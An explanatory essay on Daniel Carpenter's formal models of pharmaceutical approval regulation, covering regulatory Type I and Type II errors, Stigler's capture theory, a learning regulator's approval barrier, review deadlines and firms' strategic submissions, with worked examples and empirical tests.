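# Daniel Carpenter's formal models of approval regulation and regulatory error

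## Approval regulation, its two errors and the theory of capture

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a new product before selling it, and a government agency may block the sale based on the results. Medicines are the standard example. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new prescription drug before it can be sold. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard University, built two of the early mathematical models of how such an agency behaves, the second with Michael Ting of Columbia University. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that keeps learning about a product while it waits to decide. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting 2007) adds firms that choose what to submit based on how they expect the regulator to respond. Both models bear on two old disputes about such agencies, over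 which mistakes they make and whether they serve the public or the firms they regulate.

### Testing plus a veto

The fullest definition of approval regulation is in Carpenter's later essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on whether the same regime would suit the most advanced AI models. Under this definition, the regulator must both require the firm to experiment with the product before marketing it and use the data from those experiments to decide whether the firm may market all of it, part of it or none.

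Many rules resemble approval regulation but lack either its requirement for experimental evidence or its gatekeeper. Governments everywhere require a fee, a form or some other procedure before a business may lawfully sell, which makes entry harder but doesn't make it depend on experimental evidence. The FDA mostly inspects food and does not decide whether it may enter the market. Workplace safety officials likewise inspect factories. Many consumer products undergo tests, but no agency reviews the results before deciding whether a new product may go on sale.

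The veto gives the testing rules their force, because a firm that needs the regulator's consent has to run trials that the regulator will accept. Carpenter attributes the main cost of the regime to those trials and comparatively little to the decision itself. The regulator also tends to set a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so firms experiment more than they otherwise would. Whether the extra experimentation is a gain depends partly on how much the resulting knowledge is worth to everyone else.

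A firm first tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before the first human trial, it files its plans with the FDA, which has an initial 30 days to review them and can stop a trial with a "clinical hold", as FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explain. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in people without the disease. Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients. The firm then submits a new drug application. According to the FDA, the agency has 60 days to decide whether to file the application for review, after which a team evaluates the research, inspectors visit the manufacturing plants, and reviewers either approve the drug or issue a "complete response letter", which withholds approval. The firm may then submit more data. After approval, the FDA can still demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

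The amount of testing the regulator requires before approving a drug has varied. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, approvals most often rested on a single study. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) set out further measures to speed up clinical research, from the first filing to the late-stage trials. The two powers remain in place, but firms now give the regulator less evidence, which makes it more likely to misjudge a drug.

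### Type I and Type II errors

The names for a regulator's mistakes come from statistics. A statistical test starts from a default hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence overturns it. Rejecting a true default is a Type I error, and keeping a false one is a Type II error. For a drug regulator, the natural default is that a product should stay off the market until its maker proves otherwise. In Carpenter and Ting's usage, a Type I error is therefore approving a product that the regulator should have refused, and a Type II error is refusing or delaying one that it should have approved.

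Their example of a Type I error is Vioxx, a drug for osteoarthritis. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps found that those taking it had twice the control group's rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, suggested in a controversial memorandum that using Vioxx instead of other drugs in its class had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. The decisive trial came after the FDA approved the drug, so the harm alone does not show whether the agency could have known better at the time.

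For Type II errors, Carpenter and Ting turn to beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload by blocking adrenaline receptors. Critics of the FDA have long complained that these drugs reached American patients late. William Wardell estimated that the late introduction of one of them, alprenolol, for high blood pressure and angina caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible, but they knew of no later study that had confirmed or refuted it, and they warn that Wardell and his co-author Louis Lasagna did not use a rigorous statistical method. They also found poor support for a rival account by Philip Hilts, which attributed fewer deaths to the delay and placed less blame on the FDA.

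The evidence is weaker for the beta-blockers because the harm from a bad refusal is harder to measure. Investigators can count the patients injured by a bad approval, but the victims of a bad refusal die of a disease they already had, and someone must estimate how many of them the missing drug would have saved. Carpenter and Ting confined their statistical work to Type I errors for a related reason. Most drugs that succeed abroad eventually win American approval, so the list of wrongly refused ones is very short, and nobody can list the good drugs that every country turned down. Interest groups nevertheless apply pressure over both errors. Groups representing patients with a particular disease tend to press for quicker approvals, while consumer safety groups tend to favour slower ones.

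The numbering of the two errors is not fixed, and Carpenter's writings use it both ways. In the 2007 paper, letting a dangerous product past the regulator is a Type I error. In the 2024 essay it is a Type II error. Carpenter worries there that an agency with too many AI models to examine would commit more "Type II inspection errors", by which he means failing to detect a risk that is present. The inspector's default is that there is no hazard, so missing one means keeping a false default. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, also call the approval of an unsafe drug a Type II error. In what follows, Type I always means a wrongful approval and Type II a wrongful refusal or delay.

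### Stigler's inference

Many critics of regulation have cared less about error than about who profits. The most influential was George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry with political power will usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because established firms would have to share the cash with every newcomer. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also examined American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s and found them looser where the average railway haul was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less.

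This is the best-known statement of what scholars call capture, the control of a regulator by the industry or firms it regulates. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article. When Stigler republished the essay in a 1975 book, he drew a rule for research from it. He wrote that a policy's announced goals may have little to do with what it does, and that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Under this rule, researchers would infer a law's purpose from who gains by it.

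Carpenter opened his 2004 paper with that passage because the record of drug approval seems to fit its reasoning. Lacy Glenn Thomas had found that the 1962 drug law, which required firms to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, cut innovation more at small firms than at large ones. The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, reported in 1995 that firms with more submissions got shorter reviews. Other studies found that large, established firms won approval faster. By Stigler's rule, this evidence would mean that the FDA exists to protect those firms.

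In an essay for ProMarket (2021), Carpenter recalled that the established drug companies with most to gain from the laws of 1938 and 1962 had fought both of them "tooth and nail". Their opposition is strong evidence against the idea that the industry designed drug regulation for itself. But firms could still have lost the fight in Congress and later won over the officials who administer the law, which Stigler's theory also allows.

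Stigler wrote mostly about how an industry keeps outsiders out, but later scholars extended his theory to regulation that favours large firms over small ones. Within an industry, he observed that politics tends to favour small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Carpenter defends the extension on the ground that Stigler often meant the established firms when he wrote "the industry", and that a small firm is a newcomer that has only just got in. This defence is reasonable for drugs, where each product needs a fresh permission to enter. The oil quotas still show that capture does not automatically give large firms an advantage.

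Carpenter mainly objects to the logic of inferring capture from an observed advantage, which can have several causes. He proposes a thought experiment in which all firms have equal political influence and make equally good products. If large, old firms would still get faster decisions in that world, then faster decisions alone cannot prove capture.

### Signals, priors and the value of waiting

Mary Olson had already offered an alternative explanation in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997), which studied how long the FDA took to review new drug applications between 1990 and 1992. She found that firm characteristics still affected review time after controlling for the characteristics of the drugs. She argued that reviewers read most of these firm characteristics as signals of a firm's reputation or the quality of its application. Such signals make a reviewer less uncertain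 about approving a dangerous or useless drug, so the reviewer decides sooner. On this account, large firms get faster decisions because size is associated with things a conscientious official would want to know.

Olson's results do not consistently favor large firms. Firms that spent heavily on research got shorter reviews, as did firms with more employees and more applications, but less diversified firms also did better than more diversified ones, although large companies typically have a wide range of products. This pattern is hard to explain by political power alone. The study covers only three years, and Carpenter and colleagues note that Olson did not try to measure political clout directly and that work of this kind left out drugs the FDA had not approved. In *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, Olson (2000) later found that reviewers responded less to differences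 among firms once companies began to pay fees for the review of their drugs. The advantage of particular firms evidently depends in part on the agency's incentives, though this does not establish where the advantage came from.

To turn such an explanation into a model, one has to specify how a regulator learns. A prior is what the regulator believes about a product before new evidence arrives, including how sure it is. A posterior is its belief after combining the prior with that evidence. Suppose that one regulator has seen 20 patients take similar drugs, of whom one came to harm, and another has seen 2,000, of whom 100 came to harm. Both expect a harm rate of 5 per cent. Now a trial of 100 patients produces a single case of harm. If each regulator pools the old cases with the new, the first lowers its estimate to 1.7 per cent and the second only to 4.8 per cent, because the first had less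 evidence before the trial.

Learning affects the timing of a decision when the decision is hard to undo. The FDA can recall a drug, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that a recall does not restore the agency's reputation and may damage it further, because recalling a drug amounts to admitting an error. Waiting therefore has value as a chance to avoid a mistake that the regulator could not undo.

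An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a drug's benefit is worth 10 and its harm is either 0 or 16, with equal odds. The expected harm is 8, so immediate approval yields 2 on average and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose one more trial would reveal the true harm, but the delay would mean a loss of 1. The regulator would then approve the harmless drug for a gain of 10 and refuse the harmful one for a gain of 0. This averages 5, or 4 after subtracting the loss from delay, so waiting is better. If the harm were instead either 7 or 9, the expected harm would still be 8, but the regulator would approve the drug either way. The trial would gain nothing, so the regulator should approve at once.

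Less uncertainty can thus bring faster approval even when the expected danger is the same. In Olson's account, firms benefit because their characteristics point to a better product or application, whereas in Carpenter's 2004 model a firm can benefit merely because the regulator knows it well, even if its safety record is somewhat below average.

### What earlier work took as given

Earlier formal research on regulatory error had taken three approaches. Economists had studied optimal stopping, the problem of choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act, for a single decision-maker. Scholars of administration had compared ways of arranging an agency. They found that fewer good products are lost but more bad ones get through when any of several independent units can approve a product, and that the reverse happens when a product must pass several reviewers in sequence. Others had traced mistakes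 to officials' limited attention and reasoning. Carpenter extended the 2004 model of optimal stopping to include the regulator's memory of each firm's earlier products and the pressure of organised patients for treatment.

Carpenter and Ting observed that all of this work took the flow of cases to the regulator as given. The 2004 model also did this by assuming that products arrive at a constant rate, however strict the agency is. Carpenter called this assumption the model's principal constraint. In practice, firms do most of the sorting before the FDA rules on a drug. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had entered human testing. Companies had submitted 2,789 of these, about one in six, and had abandoned the others or left them in limbo.

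A company that expects a refusal may decide not to apply, to save the cost, and one that expects a lenient review may submit a drug it privately doubts. The mix of good and bad products the regulator sees therefore depends on how strict firms expect it to be, and the regulator, knowing this, has reason to adjust its own behaviour. The 2007 model includes this interaction. In it, the firm starts out knowing more about the product than the regulator does and chooses whether to test, submit or withdraw it, so the decision to apply gives the regulator evidence about the product.

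## When a learning regulator approves a product

In the 2004 model, a product has already reached the regulator, which must decide when to approve it. The regulator knows how well the product works but not how much harm it will do. It watches harm accumulate in trials, revises its estimate, and at every moment either approves the product or waits for more results. It cannot permanently reject a product or recall one after approval.

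### Learning from noisy trials

Carpenter writes the harm observed by time t as

X(t) = μt + σz(t).

Here μ is the product's true danger, the harm it does per unit of time, and σz(t) is noise. z(t) follows Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, with an average of zero and a variance of t. True harm grows in proportion to time, while the noise typically grows only with the square root of time, so a long enough trial reveals μ. A larger σ makes μ harder to estimate.

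Before the review, the regulator believes that the danger of products follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s. Its estimate during the review, μ̂, is a weighted average of m and the rate of harm seen so far, and the weight shifts towards the trial results as they accumulate. The variance that remains is

S(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²).

For example, if s = 4 and σ² = 16, S starts at 4 and falls to 2 at t = 4 and to 1 at t = 12. The first halving takes 4 units of time and the second takes 8, so learning slows down. If m is 3 and the trials show a harm rate of 1, the estimate is 2 at t = 4 and 1.5 at t = 12. S depends only on time, so the regulator knows in advance how sure it will be at any date, but it doesn't know what its estimate will be.

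### The approval barrier

Approval brings the regulator a one-time payoff, A, which reflects the political demand for the product. The harm from the product continues indefinitely, so if the regulator discounts the future at rate δ, a danger of μ gives it a total loss of μ/δ. A regulator certain of μ would therefore approve whenever μ was below δA.

An uncertain regulator holds out for a lower figure. It approves when its estimate falls to the approval barrier, which Carpenter derives as

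η(t) = δA − [S(t)²/(2σ²)] F″.

F is the value to the regulator of a case it has not yet decided, as a function of the current estimate of danger, and F″ is the curvature of F. The regulator can approve after good news and hold off after bad news, so good news raises F by more than equally bad news lowers it. F therefore curves upwards and F″ is positive. If the two effects cancelled out, F would be a straight line, F″ would be zero and more information would be worthless.

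Over a short interval, the variance of the change in the estimate is S²/σ² per unit of time. The fraction S²/(2σ²) is half that variance, so it reflects how much the estimate is still likely to move. Multiplying the fraction by F″ gives the value of waiting, and the barrier lies below δA by that amount.

In the example, the fraction falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.125 at t = 4 and 0.03 at t = 12. F″ also changes, so the barrier does not rise in exactly these proportions, but the whole term tends to zero and the barrier rises towards δA. The regulator becomes less demanding because it has less left to learn. Early in the review, it may refuse to approve a product with an estimated danger of 1.5, then approve it later on the same estimate.

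### What follows for approvals and errors

Very quick approvals are rare in this model. The chance of approval at any moment, given no approval so far, starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. This pattern assumes the estimate begins above the barrier, since the regulator would immediately approve a product that started below it. Carpenter adds that delay is harder on small firms, which may need the revenue from one product to survive.

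Some products never win approval even though the regulator cannot formally reject them. If μ is above δA, the estimate eventually settles above the barrier, and the review never ends unless the estimate dipped to the barrier earlier. Carpenter compares this with the FDA's practice of withholding approval without a final refusal.

If μ is below δA and the firm can keep testing forever, further trials will eventually correct any unlucky run of results and the estimate must reach the barrier, so a Type II error can only be a delay. But a firm that pays for its trials may give up before then, and a patient who dies during the delay is no better off than under a permanent refusal. A Type I error can be permanent, because a lucky run of results may bring a dangerous product's estimate down to the barrier, and approval then ends the learning.

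Political demand for a drug speeds its approval. In Carpenter's model, A rises with the number of patients and with a "political multiplier", the number of people per patient who press for the drug. The multiplier can exceed one because relatives, friends and other allies also lobby. A larger A raises δA, so the regulator accepts more danger and approves sooner. In this basic version, A does not depend on which firm made the product.

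### Why the regulator may favour a firm it knows

To let firms differ, Carpenter divides a product's danger into a part specific to the product and a part, ξ, common to everything the firm makes. Across firms, ξ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a new firm, the regulator is unsure about both parts, so the variance of its initial belief about the product's danger is s + 1. Each earlier submission from the same firm reduces the regulator's uncertainty about ξ.

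With s = 4, the variance at the start of review is 5 for a newcomer's product and 4 for a product from a firm whose ξ the regulator knows exactly. The value of waiting depends on the square of this variance, which is 25 for the newcomer and 16 for the known firm. Carpenter concludes that the barrier is higher for the familiar firm and that its products win approval sooner. Large firms submit more products, so they would have this advantage even in Carpenter's thought experiment of equal firms.

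A familiar firm's advantage can outweigh a poor safety record. A bad record raises the regulator's initial estimate of a product's danger, but familiarity raises the barrier below which that estimate must fall for approval, and the barrier may rise by more than the estimate. Suppose that two products produce identical trial results and that at some date the barrier is 1.2 for an unknown firm and 1.5 for a known one. The regulator's estimate is 1.3 for the unknown firm's product and 1.45 for the known firm's, which is higher because of the firm's record. The regulator approves the known firm's product, because its estimate is below the barrier, and keeps studying the other.

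This can happen only if the record is not too bad and approval comes early. In the running example, the gap between the two squared variances shrinks from 9 at the start to 0.9 at t = 4 and 0.1 at t = 12. The penalty for a bad record shrinks more slowly, to half its original size at t = 4 and a quarter at t = 12.

Carpenter's argument for the familiarity advantage has a gap, however. He proves that familiarity reduces the regulator's uncertainty, which lowers the value of waiting, but a regulator that starts out surer also changes its mind more slowly. If m is 3 and the trials show a harm rate of 1, the estimate at t = 4 is 1.89 for the unknown firm and 2 for the perfectly known one, so the known firm's product has made less progress towards approval. Carpenter discusses a related objection, that a more volatile process may reach a barrier sooner, and replies that σ is the same for every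 product. But the estimate's volatility also depends on S, so his reply does not settle the matter. Familiarity speeds approval only if it affects the barrier more than it affects the estimate.

Large firms' advantage also requires the agency to remember what it learns about firms. Carpenter expects the advantage to persist under cruder forms of learning as long as experience makes the regulator's view of a firm more precise, but it may disappear if officials' first impression biases how they interpret all later evidence. Departing staff take their knowledge of firms with them. He conjectures that this would hurt famous firms least, because newcomers would already know their public reputations, so high turnover could widen the advantage of large firms.

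### Why the first drugs for a disease may move faster

Large firms may also benefit from patient pressure if they are the first to enter new markets. Carpenter assumes that patients press the regulator mainly when they have no treatment, and that those helped by one drug stop pressing for others. Each approval therefore leaves the regulator with less to gain from the next. He notes that AIDS activists pressed the FDA hard while it was reviewing the drug ddI, but protested the price of an earlier drug, AZT, at the New York Stock Exchange. In their 2004 working paper, Carpenter and colleagues observed that later AIDS drugs tended to take longer to approve, although they were arguably better than AZT in many respects.

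Suppose each new drug cures half of the patients still uncured. The first cures 0.5 of the original group, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. If the drugs are equally dangerous, the first has the highest payoff and the shortest expected review. Carpenter calls this early-entrant protection.

A better drug can still be at a disadvantage if it arrives late. If the first drug cures half of the patients, even a perfect second drug can cure only the other half, so its payoff is no higher than the first drug's. If the first cures 10 per cent, a second that cures more than about 11 per cent has the higher payoff. The first drug's protection is therefore strongest when it is a good drug. This protection weakens when the regulator expects other good drugs soon, because the first drug then matters less.

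Carpenter also claims that the protection is concave, meaning that the second entrant faces the largest additional delay and later gaps are smaller. But his expression for expected approval time, 1/(δA − μ), gives the opposite result. The calculation below, which is not in his paper, scales the payoffs so that δA is 1 for the first drug and gives every drug a danger of 0.1.

| Drug | δA | Fall in δA from the previous drug | Expected time | Additional wait |
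|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | – | 1.1 | – |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

The time gap triples while the payoff gap halves. Under this expression, the time gaps widen whenever each drug cures the same share of the remaining patients, μ is not negative, and δA stays above μ. The expected wait grows without limit as δA falls towards μ. Carpenter proves concavity for the likelihood of protection, which does not establish that the time gaps shrink. The calculation leaves out drugs still in development, and the expression treats progress towards approval as steady. Earlier drugs still have shorter expected reviews, but Carpenter has not shown that the first entrant's lead over the second is the largest.

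### Separating learning from capture

Stigler's theory of capture also predicts quick approval for large firms and early entrants, but Carpenter identifies several observations that could distinguish the two explanations. If regulators are learning, the advantage of size should shrink or disappear once researchers account for a firm's previous submissions. The firm's safety record should affect decisions, and familiarity should matter less where the agency has a poor memory. The advantage of early entry should depend on how well patients are organised, how good the first drug is and which drugs the agency expects next. Under capture, how well producers are organised should matter instead. Familiarity should also speed approval among products of equal quality, which distinguishes Carpenter's account from Olson's.

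Carpenter and colleagues tested several of these predictions on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. They measured political clout with data such as lobbying budgets and found no consistent evidence that it shortened reviews. Familiarity accounted for 30 to 55 per cent of the large-firm advantage, and adding early entry raised the share to as much as 70 per cent. These results favour learning over capture, but only 538 drugs had data on the firm, and lobbying budgets may miss informal influence. The researchers also treated unapproved drugs as if their reviews had merely been cut off, although they acknowledged that these drugs were of lower quality than approved ones.

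*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), by Zucker, Carpenter and five others, later tested the effect of entry order on 1,080 new drugs that firms submitted from 1950 to 2006 and the FDA eventually approved. Later entrants waited longer, with an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order associated with 3.6 more months of expected review. Characteristics of the disease strongly influenced this pattern but characteristics of the firm did not, as one would expect if the pattern arose from the influence of patients rather than producers.

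The pattern grew stronger after the 1962 drug law, and the 1992 law that introduced review fees did not change it. The sample left out unapproved drugs, as earlier studies had. The single figure of 3.6 months also does not show whether the delays between successive entrants grow or shrink.

### When a deadline cuts learning short

The 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, makes it possible to study the value of waiting more directly. Drug companies agreed to pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA agreed to complete 90 per cent of them within six months for "priority" drugs and twelve months for others. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten when it reauthorised the programme in 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed these targets.

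A deadline may force the regulator to decide while it still has much to learn. In the running example, stopping at t = 4 instead of t = 12 leaves a variance of 2 instead of 1. If the consequences of missing the deadline are serious enough, the regulator will approve some products it would otherwise have kept studying. A deadline does not have to produce rushed approvals, because the regulator can also meet it by withholding approval for now, which returns the work to the firm.

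Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) modelled deadlines in *The Downside of Deadlines* and found that deadlines shorten decision times but have a highly non-linear effect on the regulator's behaviour. The smooth flow of evidence in the 2004 model may make learning look easier than it is. In Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, the regulator also faces rare but stark events, which can increase its rate of error.

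Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for such errors in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent notice of serious risk on its label. They originally reported such problems in 14 per cent of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3 per cent of the others.

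The FDA found mistakes in the data, and one of its economists, Clark Nardinelli, wrote to the journal. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black box warnings but said that many were missing from the FDA's own records. He released his data and a 151-page memorandum. The corrected rates were 15 per cent for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent for the 226 others. The association remained, but the ratio between the rates fell from nearly five to three. These rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

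*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues 2011, in print 2012), a longer follow-up, begins by examining when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the estimated approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth and nearly twelve times that in the eighth. Rates were also high in the seventh and ninth months, after the deadline had passed. Before the deadlines existed, approvals showed no comparable peak in the sixth month.

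The follow-up examined what happened to drugs approved after 1992. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times those for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 32. Safety alerts were also more common among drugs approved near a deadline.

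A difficult drug might take longer to review and cause more problems after approval, even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs and by comparing approvals near the deadline with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992. The association remained, although these comparisons cannot rule out every hidden difference between drugs. They suspect that the harm occurs late in the review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the warnings on the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of having too little time at this stage. Drugs approved just before a deadline also appeared less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two models.

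## Which products firms submit, and which errors follow

In the 2004 model, bad approvals come from lucky trial results. Carpenter and Ting built their 2007 model around a different source of error, the firm's private knowledge of its product. The regulator cannot tell whether an application comes from a firm that doubts its drug or from one with good reason to be confident.

### The firm's choices and the regulator's standard

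Each product has an unknown quality x, which is the probability that any one test of it succeeds. The firm begins with an estimate of x, as if it had already seen n tests, with m successes if the product is strong and m − 1 if it is weak. The firm knows whether its product is strong or weak, but the regulator knows only that a share p of products are strong.

The firm can then run up to two real tests in sequence, each with an experimentation cost, and the regulator observes them. At any point the firm may withdraw, or it may apply for approval and pay a submission cost. The regulator can only accept or reject the application. If it accepts, the firm receives x and the regulator receives x − k, where k is the regulator's quality standard. The firm is willing to sell any product that covers its costs, so the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's.

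Suppose n = 10, m = 3, p = 0.3 and k = 0.32. Each real test adds one to the number of tests and, if it succeeds, one to the number of successes. A strong product with one success therefore has an expected quality of 4/11.

| Test record | Strong product | Weak product |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| One failure | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| One success | 0.364 | 0.273 |
| One success and one failure | 0.333 | 0.250 |
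| Two successes | 0.417 | 0.333 |

A strong product meets the standard of 0.32 once it has one success, even if it also has a failure, while a weak product needs two successes. Carpenter and Ting restrict k so that this always holds.

They count an approval as a Type I error if the product's expected quality, given what the firm knew at the time, was below k, whether or not the product later hurts anyone. Under this definition, a regulator that shared the firm's information and could run the tests itself would never make an error.

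### Why weak products get through

The regulator rejects any product without a success and accepts any product with two, so only products with exactly one are hard to judge. Suppose each test costs 0.002 and each application costs 0.15, and that only firms with strong products apply after one successful test. The regulator would accept all of these products, because their expected quality is 0.364. But a firm with a weak product would then expect 0.273 − 0.15 = 0.123 from applying and only 0.048 from testing again, so it would apply too. Once all the firms with weak products applied, average quality would drop to 0.308 and the regulator would want to reject everything.

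So there is no equilibrium in which firms submit only strong products at this stage and the regulator approves them all. (In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone.) Carpenter and Ting find two other equilibria.

In the early-submission equilibrium, the regulator rejects just enough applications to make a firm with a weak product indifferent between applying and testing again. Testing again gives the firm a 3/11 chance of a second success, after which approval is certain, so its expected gain is 3/11 × (0.333 − 0.15) − 0.002 = 0.048. Applying now has the same expected gain if the chance of acceptance is 0.726, so the regulator rejects about 27 per cent of these applications. A firm with a strong product expects 0.114 from applying and 0.095 from testing again, so it always applies.

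Firms also submit about 59 per cent of the weak products with one success, and test the rest again. Strong products then make up 52 per cent of applications, and average quality is exactly 0.32, so the regulator too is indifferent between approving and refusing. It approves a weak product in 0.726 × 0.48 = 0.348 of applications and refuses a strong one in 0.274 × 0.52 = 0.142. The review keeps out some of the worst products, but those it approves at this stage are on average only just good enough.

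In the late-submission equilibrium, the regulator would reject any application based on a single test, so every firm that succeeds once tests again. If the second test fails, firms submit all the strong products and about 11 per cent of the weak ones, and the regulator accepts 60 per cent of these applications.

The late-submission equilibrium exists whenever the average product with one success is below k. The early one exists if that average is at least k, or if the submission cost exceeds the experimentation cost by a large enough margin (more than 0.091 in this example). Both exist here, and Carpenter and Ting do not say which to expect.

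For 1,000 products, the example implies about 67 Type I errors and 45 wrongful refusals in the early-submission equilibrium, compared with about 14 and 43 in the late-submission equilibrium. The paper does not include this calculation. In the late-submission equilibrium, however, all 90 strong products that passed their first test must go through a second, even though they already met the standard. Carpenter and Ting count this delay as a Type II error.

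Costs can completely separate strong products from weak ones. Suppose a weak product has failed its first test and applying costs 0.24. Even if the regulator accepted every product that went on to succeed, the firm could expect only 2/11 × (0.25 − 0.24) = 0.0018 from another test, which is less than the test costs. The firm therefore abandons the product, so every application with a failure followed by a success comes from a strong product, and the regulator can approve them all without error.

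### How costs change the errors

The next table shows the share of applications that end in each error in the early-submission equilibrium, first with the original costs and then with one cost raised.

| Error and test record | Original costs | Experimentation cost 0.0035 | Submission cost 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, one success | 0.348 | 0.346 | 0.412 |
| Type II, one success | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.073 |
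| Type I, failure then success | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| Type II, failure then success | 0.299 | 0.271 | 0.131 |

A higher submission cost raises Type I errors after both records. It discourages firms with weak products from applying, so the regulator needs fewer rejections to deter them. The regulator therefore approves more products of every kind, including weak ones.

The experimentation cost has opposite effects on how often the regulator accepts the two records, because a firm with a weak product faces a different choice in each case. After a success, the firm can apply or test again. More expensive tests make applying at once more tempting, so the regulator must reject more often to discourage it. After a failure, the firm must either pay for another test before applying or give up. More expensive tests themselves discourage firms with weak products from continuing, so the regulator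 can accept more of the products that succeed on the next test.

Carpenter and Ting assume that large firms have lower experimentation costs, because they have usually developed similar drugs before and benefit from economies of scale. The model predicts that when development is short, Type I errors are more common in large firms' applications and Type II errors are more common in small firms', and that this pattern reverses when development is long.

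These effects are tiny in the example, where raising the experimentation cost by 75 per cent moves the Type I rate by less than one percentage point in either direction. Carpenter and Ting also predict that size makes no difference among small firms, whose costs are so high that they either do not apply early or abandon weak products after a failure. In the example, neither happens at any experimentation cost within the model's limit. The cost would have to reach 0.018 before firms abandoned weak products after a failure, and the limit is 0.0038. The submission cost largely determines which of these situations a firm is in.

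A change in the standard can leave the refusal rate unchanged. If k rises from 0.32 to 0.33, the regulator still rejects 27 per cent of applications with one success, but the share of weak products that firms submit falls from 59 to 38 per cent, and the Type I rate falls from 0.348 to 0.269.

Carpenter and Ting conclude from these results that consumer groups that fear bad drugs should want a higher approval standard and cheaper applications, while patient groups that fear refusals should want a lower standard and more expensive applications.

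### Label revisions and foreign withdrawals

To test these predictions, Carpenter and Ting first measured bad approvals using a General Accounting Office (GAO) report, *FDA Drug Review* (1990). The report compared the original and most recent labels of 198 drugs that the FDA had approved from 1976 to 1985, and found that serious risks had emerged after approval for 102 of them. Carpenter and Ting had data on the firm for 196 of the drugs, and scored each by the number of lines GAO used to describe its significant label revisions. Scores ranged from 0, for half the sample, to 48.

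This is a loose measure of error. Of the 102 drugs with serious new risks, 96 were still on sale in September 1989, and the FDA considered their benefits greater than their risks. GAO did not try to determine whether the risks could have been found before approval or how many patients had been exposed to them. Rare harms are more likely to be found when more patients take a drug, so a large firm with wide sales might have more label revisions even if its approved drugs were no worse.

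The second measure covers 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards. It counts an approval as an error if the drug was later withdrawn from at least one highly developed foreign market, which happened to 6.1 per cent of them.

Both tests measure a firm's size by the number of drugs it had previously taken into human trials, and the amount of experimentation by the months of human testing before the application. The results below are for larger firms, because the model's distinctive predictions are about them. Standard errors are in brackets. The sizes of the coefficients can't be compared between tests, because the label test uses the number of earlier drugs and the withdrawal test uses its logarithm.

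| Test | Months of development | Drugs | Predicted sign | Coefficient on firm size | Passes 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label revisions | Under 72 | 18 | + | 0.173 (0.071) | Yes |
| Label revisions | Under 96 | 34 | + | 0.019 (0.032) | No |
| Label revisions | Over 72 | 66 | − | −0.026 (0.014) | No |
| Label revisions | Over 96 | 50 | − | −0.059 (0.023) | Yes |
| Withdrawals, linear model | Under 120 | 151 | + | 0.016 (0.043) | No |
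| Withdrawals, probit model | Under 120 | 45 | + | 0.371 (0.453) | No |
| Withdrawals, linear model | Over 120 | 286 | − | −0.042 (0.023) | No |
| Withdrawals, probit model | Over 120 | 205 | − | −0.362 (0.179) | Yes |

All eight coefficients have the predicted sign, but only three are significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. The evidence that large firms' drugs are riskier after short development comes from only 18 drugs. Raising the cut-off for short development from 72 to 96 months increases the sample to 34 drugs and shrinks the coefficient by almost 90 per cent.

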